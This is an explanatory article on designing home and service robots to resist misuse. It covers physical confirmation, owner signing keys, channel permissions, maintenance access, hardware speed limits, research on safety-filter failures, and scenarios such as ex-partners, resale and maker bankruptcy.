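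The check is better suited to changes that owners rarely make, such as adding an administrator, replacing the software or erasing the robot. It also makes sense to require a touch only for changes that give someone more access. On Roborock's S7 MaxV Ultra, for example, the owner can turn remote viewing off in the app but can turn it on only at the vacuum.

Requiring a button press on the robot is a nuisance for an owner who is abroad, and worse for one who can't bend down to reach a vacuum. It also doesn't stop a guest, a burglar or a child from pressing the button. If the robot's main computer reads the button, an intruder with root access may be able to fake a press, so a separate chip should confirm the press.

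### Signed firmware and the owner's own key

Spot checks signatures at every stage of startup and runs only system software that Boston Dynamics has approved. According to the company, a restart removes any temporary change an intruder has made to that software, and Spot will not operate if someone has changed it permanently. Makris warned that an intruder could hide a program in the startup routine of a Unitree robot.

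Signatures show where software came from, but not whether it is safe. UniPwn was a flaw in Unitree's own firmware, so signing that firmware would not have stopped the first break-in.

The drawback is that Spot's owner can't replace the system software, though Boston Dynamics offers other ways to customise the robot. Owners can write programs that command Spot through a documented interface, and they can attach their own equipment, which can use that interface once a logged-in user approves it. They can also install their own programs on the Site Hub, a server for managing the robots. These options would satisfy many people who want a robot to do something new, but not someone who wants to inspect or replace the software the maker installed.

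Some phones give their owners that freedom without abandoning signatures. Android Open Source Project's *Device state* describes how a phone can accept software signed with either the maker's key or one that the owner has added. Google's Pixel phones allow this. The guidelines say that:

- adding or removing the owner's key should require physical confirmation
- only the end user should be able to add it, not the factory or a shop
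- the phone should store it where tampering is detectable
- the phone should show a notice every time it starts with the owner's version

Android also erases the user's data whenever someone unlocks the phone's bootloader or locks it again, so a thief who unlocks it to install spying software can't read the old messages.

A robot could work in much the same way. Most robots have no screen, so the notice would have to be a spoken sentence or a coloured light, preferably with a message to everyone who uses the app. Unlocking the robot would erase its map and settings, and the owner would have to find security updates for any software they installed.

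The weak point is the owner's judgement. A fraudster could persuade an owner to approve a harmful program by offering free dance moves. A fraudster could also steal a hobbyist's signing key from a laptop, but that key would work only on robots whose owners had added it, while a maker's stolen signing key could endanger the fleet.

### Different powers for different channels

A robot should not trust every channel equally. Surve and colleagues recommend using each interface to control who can communicate, what they can send and whether it is within safe bounds, and to keep a record. For a home humanoid, the division might look like this:

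| Channel | What it could do by itself | What would need further approval |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Start ordinary chores, stop the robot, add a no-go zone | Removing a no-go zone, opening the front door |
| The owner's app | Steer the robot, edit the map, invite a guest | Adding an administrator or a signing key |
| Maintenance | Read fault records | Moving the robot or using its camera |
| Updates | Install signed security fixes | Adding a new way to control the robot remotely |

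On the G1, one spoken sentence could lead to root access. With these limits, a sentence that got past the robot's language filters could still start a chore at a bad time but could not replace the software. Spot has a simpler division between administrators, who can configure it, and users, who can only operate it.

This design is occasionally irritating. A parent carrying a baby might tell the robot it can go back into the nursery, then have to find a phone to confirm the change. Letting people add restrictions by voice also means a visiting child can ban the robot from every room, which is annoying but fairly harmless.

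The separation fails if commands sent through one channel can gain another channel's permissions. For example, a voice assistant might send its requests through the owner's app account, so that the robot treats a stranger's spoken request as a command from the owner. Each command needs a record of where it started. Spot's leases list all the programs that have held them, which helps a developer trace how control passed between programs.

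Robots differ a lot in how many such protections they have. Surve and colleagues gave three humanoids (Pepper, Digit and the G1 EDU) scores ranging from 39.9% to 79.5%. The scores depend on how the researchers weighted attacks and defences, so they don't measure the chance of a break-in.

### Maintenance access that the owner controls

Boston Dynamics can log in to a customer's Spot remotely, as Yarbo could with its mowers, but it says it does so only for support, after notifying the customer and getting their consent. An employee needs a short-lived credential for that particular robot, and the system that issues it records the employee's name and the robot. Customers can block the connection on their own network without affecting the robot's normal operation.

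This would have prevented most of what went wrong at Yarbo. But as Boston Dynamics describes it, consent is a company policy, and the robot's firewall leaves the service port open unless the customer blocks it elsewhere, which a household is unlikely to do. A home robot should keep the login closed until its owner opens it, as Yarbo has now promised for its future robots, and close it again after an hour or so.

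The log should also belong to the owner. Boston Dynamics doesn't say that customers can see its access records. A home robot could send an entry to the owner's phone as soon as someone logs in. If the only copy stayed on the robot, a technician or intruder with root access could delete it.

Owners would wait longer for some repairs if they had to approve each session, especially when they were away. If the app was also broken, they would need a button on the robot to give approval. A fraudster could also phone an owner, pretend to be from the manufacturer and ask them to open the connection. A log would at least show the victim afterwards that someone had accessed the robot.

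### Limits that no network command can lift

If all of these measures fail, a hardware limit can still reduce the harm. Spot has a hard-wired button that cuts power to its motors, and software can't override it.

The button is much more useful to someone about to lift Spot than to someone Spot is chasing, because people have to approach the robot to press it. Boston Dynamics warns that Spot's moving joints can break or amputate fingers.

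Spot also has a remote software stop. According to Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services*, Spot cuts power to its motors unless at least one program keeps checking in with this stop. The robot therefore stops if an operator withdraws permission or the connection fails.

Stopping a legged robot can be dangerous. Spot collapses if its motors suddenly lose power. Spot's older user guide says that the robot sits down after three seconds without a signal and turns off its motors after eight, and that this can cause a fall on stairs. A wheeled mower can stop without falling, so its maker has little excuse for an emergency stop that software can override.

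A speed limit avoids this problem because the robot keeps its balance. A robot's kinetic energy is proportional to the square of its speed. Sabouri's example, a 50-kilogram robot dog, carries 225 joules at 3 metres a second but only 25 at 1 metre a second. A separate motor controller could hold the robot to the lower speed whatever commands the main computer sent. Some hobbyists would object to a slower robot, but a switch inside the casing could let them raise the limit for use outdoors, where they have more space.

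Blades are harder to restrict, because people buy robot mowers to cut grass unattended. Requiring someone to press a button before every job would make the mower much less useful. The maker could instead wire a tilt or bump switch into the blade motor's power supply, so that no message could keep the blades turning after the mower was lifted or hit something. The blades could still injure a foot if they reached it before the switch operated.

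### When a movement limit fails

Keeping a robot's arm away from a child requires software, because a fixed speed limit only restricts how fast the arm moves. A safety filter is a program that checks each planned movement and changes any that would bring the robot too close to an obstacle. Some filters are mathematically guaranteed to prevent collisions.

Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not an Accident*, showed that these guarantees can fail without any break-in. Ordinary requests through the normal user interface were enough to make a humanoid collide with something. Each request was safe on its own, but together they could leave the robot in a position or at a speed where the filter could no longer prevent a collision.

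Part of the problem is choosing how strongly the filter should react. The arm's momentum can carry it into the obstacle if the filter reacts too gently, while the motors may be unable to follow if the filter commands too sharp a change. The right setting depends on the task and the room, so a maker can't choose one value that is always safe. The filters also account only for the next moment, and may avoid one obstacle by moving the robot somewhere it can't escape from.

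Bao and colleagues tested seven filters in simulation and found at least one successful attack on each. They then reproduced one attack per filter on a real Unitree G1, using only the robot's upper body and a stationary obstacle. The seven filters are variations on three basic methods, so the results are weaker evidence about safety filters in general than tests of seven unrelated methods would be.

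The attackers also knew which filter the robot used, how its maker had set it, where the obstacles were and what the robot was about to do. A stranger would seldom know all this, but someone who lived with the robot might know or work out much of it. The researchers can't say how common the dangerous situations are.

A user could probably cause the same failure by accident. In simulated situations that the researchers chose for their vulnerability, about 35% of randomly chosen extra tasks made the robot collide or get stuck.

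A maker could stop users from adding tasks to a job that is already scheduled. This would make the attack much harder, but a second person's request would have to wait even if the robot was passing the right room. Bao and colleagues also suggest stopping the robot when it hits something, though an ordinary emergency stop could make a humanoid fall. Better filters would have to plan further ahead, and doing that reliably is still an open research problem. Until then, a hardware limit on speed and force would at least make the collision less violent.

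### A shared household

If two parents, a teenager and a weekday carer share one account on a humanoid robot, the robot can't give them different permissions and the log can't show who did what. They need separate accounts, with the parents as administrators and the others as users.

The carer's access should end automatically. Boston Dynamics offers temporary accounts for the software on its Site Hub, and the administrator chooses when they expire. A family could use the same feature for a house-sitter.

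The family also needs a rule for conflicting commands. Spot's lease system lets another program take control by force, but Boston Dynamics says only someone who understands what they are interrupting should do this. In a home, anyone should be able to stop the robot, including a visitor with no account. Taking over a job is riskier, because the robot may be holding a pan of hot water. The teenager's request could wait until the robot had put the pan down.

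Separate accounts don't settle what family members may know about each other. A parent who can open the camera from work can also watch a teenager or carer. A spoken announcement when the camera turns on gives people in the room some warning, and users should not be able to turn it off from the app.

### A former partner with an account

A hostile former partner may have a genuine account, know the Wi-Fi password and have a copy of the robot's factory password. They would then pass every ownership check without having to break any of these protections.

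Removing someone's account from a robot should end their access immediately, including through any token from an earlier login. Equipment attached to Boston Dynamics' Spot robot, for example, gets a token that lasts 12 hours. If a home robot accepted such a token until it expired, a former partner could keep watching through its camera for up to 12 hours after losing their account. The robot should instead check its current list of users whenever it receives a command, and close any live video as soon as that list changes.

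If a former partner set up the robot and is its only administrator, the person who lives with it can't remove them through the app. A button on the robot that deletes every account would let the resident remove them without asking the maker to decide who owns the robot.

The same button would help a thief, who could erase a stolen robot and start using it. A maker can prevent that by requiring the previous account holder to approve a reset, as some phone makers do, but this would leave the resident dependent on the person they are trying to remove. For a home robot with a camera, the reset button seems the better choice, because replacing a stolen vacuum costs a few hundred dollars, while being watched at home by a former partner can be dangerous.

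The reset should let the resident save the access log first, because it may be evidence for the police or a court. It should also restore the manufacturer's software, in case the former partner installed something before leaving. A reset button can't protect against someone who still visits, perhaps to collect the children, because they can press it too.

### A second-hand robot

When a robot is resold, the seller wants to remove their data, and the buyer wants to be sure the seller can't get back in. One reset can meet both needs if it erases the maps and Wi-Fi password, removes the old accounts from the robot and the maker's server, and creates new secrets.

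Restoring a used robot's factory password isn't enough to lock out the seller, who may have kept a copy. Boston Dynamics advises Spot's owners to photograph the label in the battery compartment, which shows the password, before they insert the battery. The company also encourages owners to replace the factory Wi-Fi password, and a buyer would be wise to do that first.

Encryption stops people from reading a Spot's storage once it has been removed from the robot, which helps if the parts end up in a scrapyard. But Spot unlocks its own storage when it starts, so that it can work without a person entering a password. A working robot therefore still needs a proper reset before it is sold.

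The buyer may also worry that the software has been altered. Android's developers anticipated this problem in used phones that someone had unlocked. A buyer can lock the phone again and, if no warning appears at startup, can trust that it has the maker's software. Android Open Source Project's *Boot flow* distinguishes three states: green for a locked phone with the maker's key, yellow for a locked phone with an owner's key, and orange for an unlocked phone. A robot could show the same colours on a light.

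Android's rule that only the end user may add a key can't by itself stop a dishonest seller, because a phone can't distinguish a seller from an ordinary owner. The buyer has to notice the warning and know what it means. The printed manual should explain the warning, because the buyer may not trust an app the seller recommended.

### When the maker closes

Vector, a small companion robot, relied on servers run by its maker, Anki. When Anki went bankrupt, owners risked losing the use of their robots along with the servers, according to Halfacree's *Digital Dream Labs Launches Crowdfunder to Unlock and Save Anki's Vector*. Digital Dream Labs bought Anki's assets and raised money to let owners change Vector's software. It planned to sign its own versions and give the community another set of keys to sign theirs.

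The company also sold the Escape Pod, software that lets Vector work without outside servers. Digital Dream Labs' *Open Source Plus Escape Pod* calls it an "insurance policy" in case the company can no longer maintain the robot. But the company's *OSKR Users* tells owners to send in their robot's serial number and wait for a licence file. If the company closed, someone who later bought a used Vector might find nobody to issue the file.

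In April 2025, Digital Dream Labs announced the official launch of its kit for modifying robot firmware. Journal of Cyber Policy's *Digital Dream Labs Introduces Open Source Kit for Robots (OSKR)* (2025), a copy of the press release, describes the kit as able to work offline. Vector's owners were lucky that a buyer wanted to offer such a kit. A maker should build in an offline mode and a way to add keys before the first sale, because a bankrupt company may have no engineers left to develop them.

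Spot would keep working without Boston Dynamics' servers, because it stores user accounts on the robot and can run on a network with no outside connection. The company's warehouse robot can also run on such a network, although *Stretch Security* (Boston Dynamics, 2025) notes that this is not the recommended setup. But only Boston Dynamics can sign Spot's system software. If the company closed and nobody took over its keys, any flaws discovered later would go unfixed.

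Whoever buys a bankrupt maker's signing keys may be able to sign updates that every robot in the fleet will accept. Android's system doesn't solve this, because a phone with an owner's key still accepts software signed with the maker's. The owner of an abandoned robot should be able to remove the maker's key, confirming the change by touching the robot. They would then give up any later official updates, including good ones from a buyer who wanted to rescue the product.
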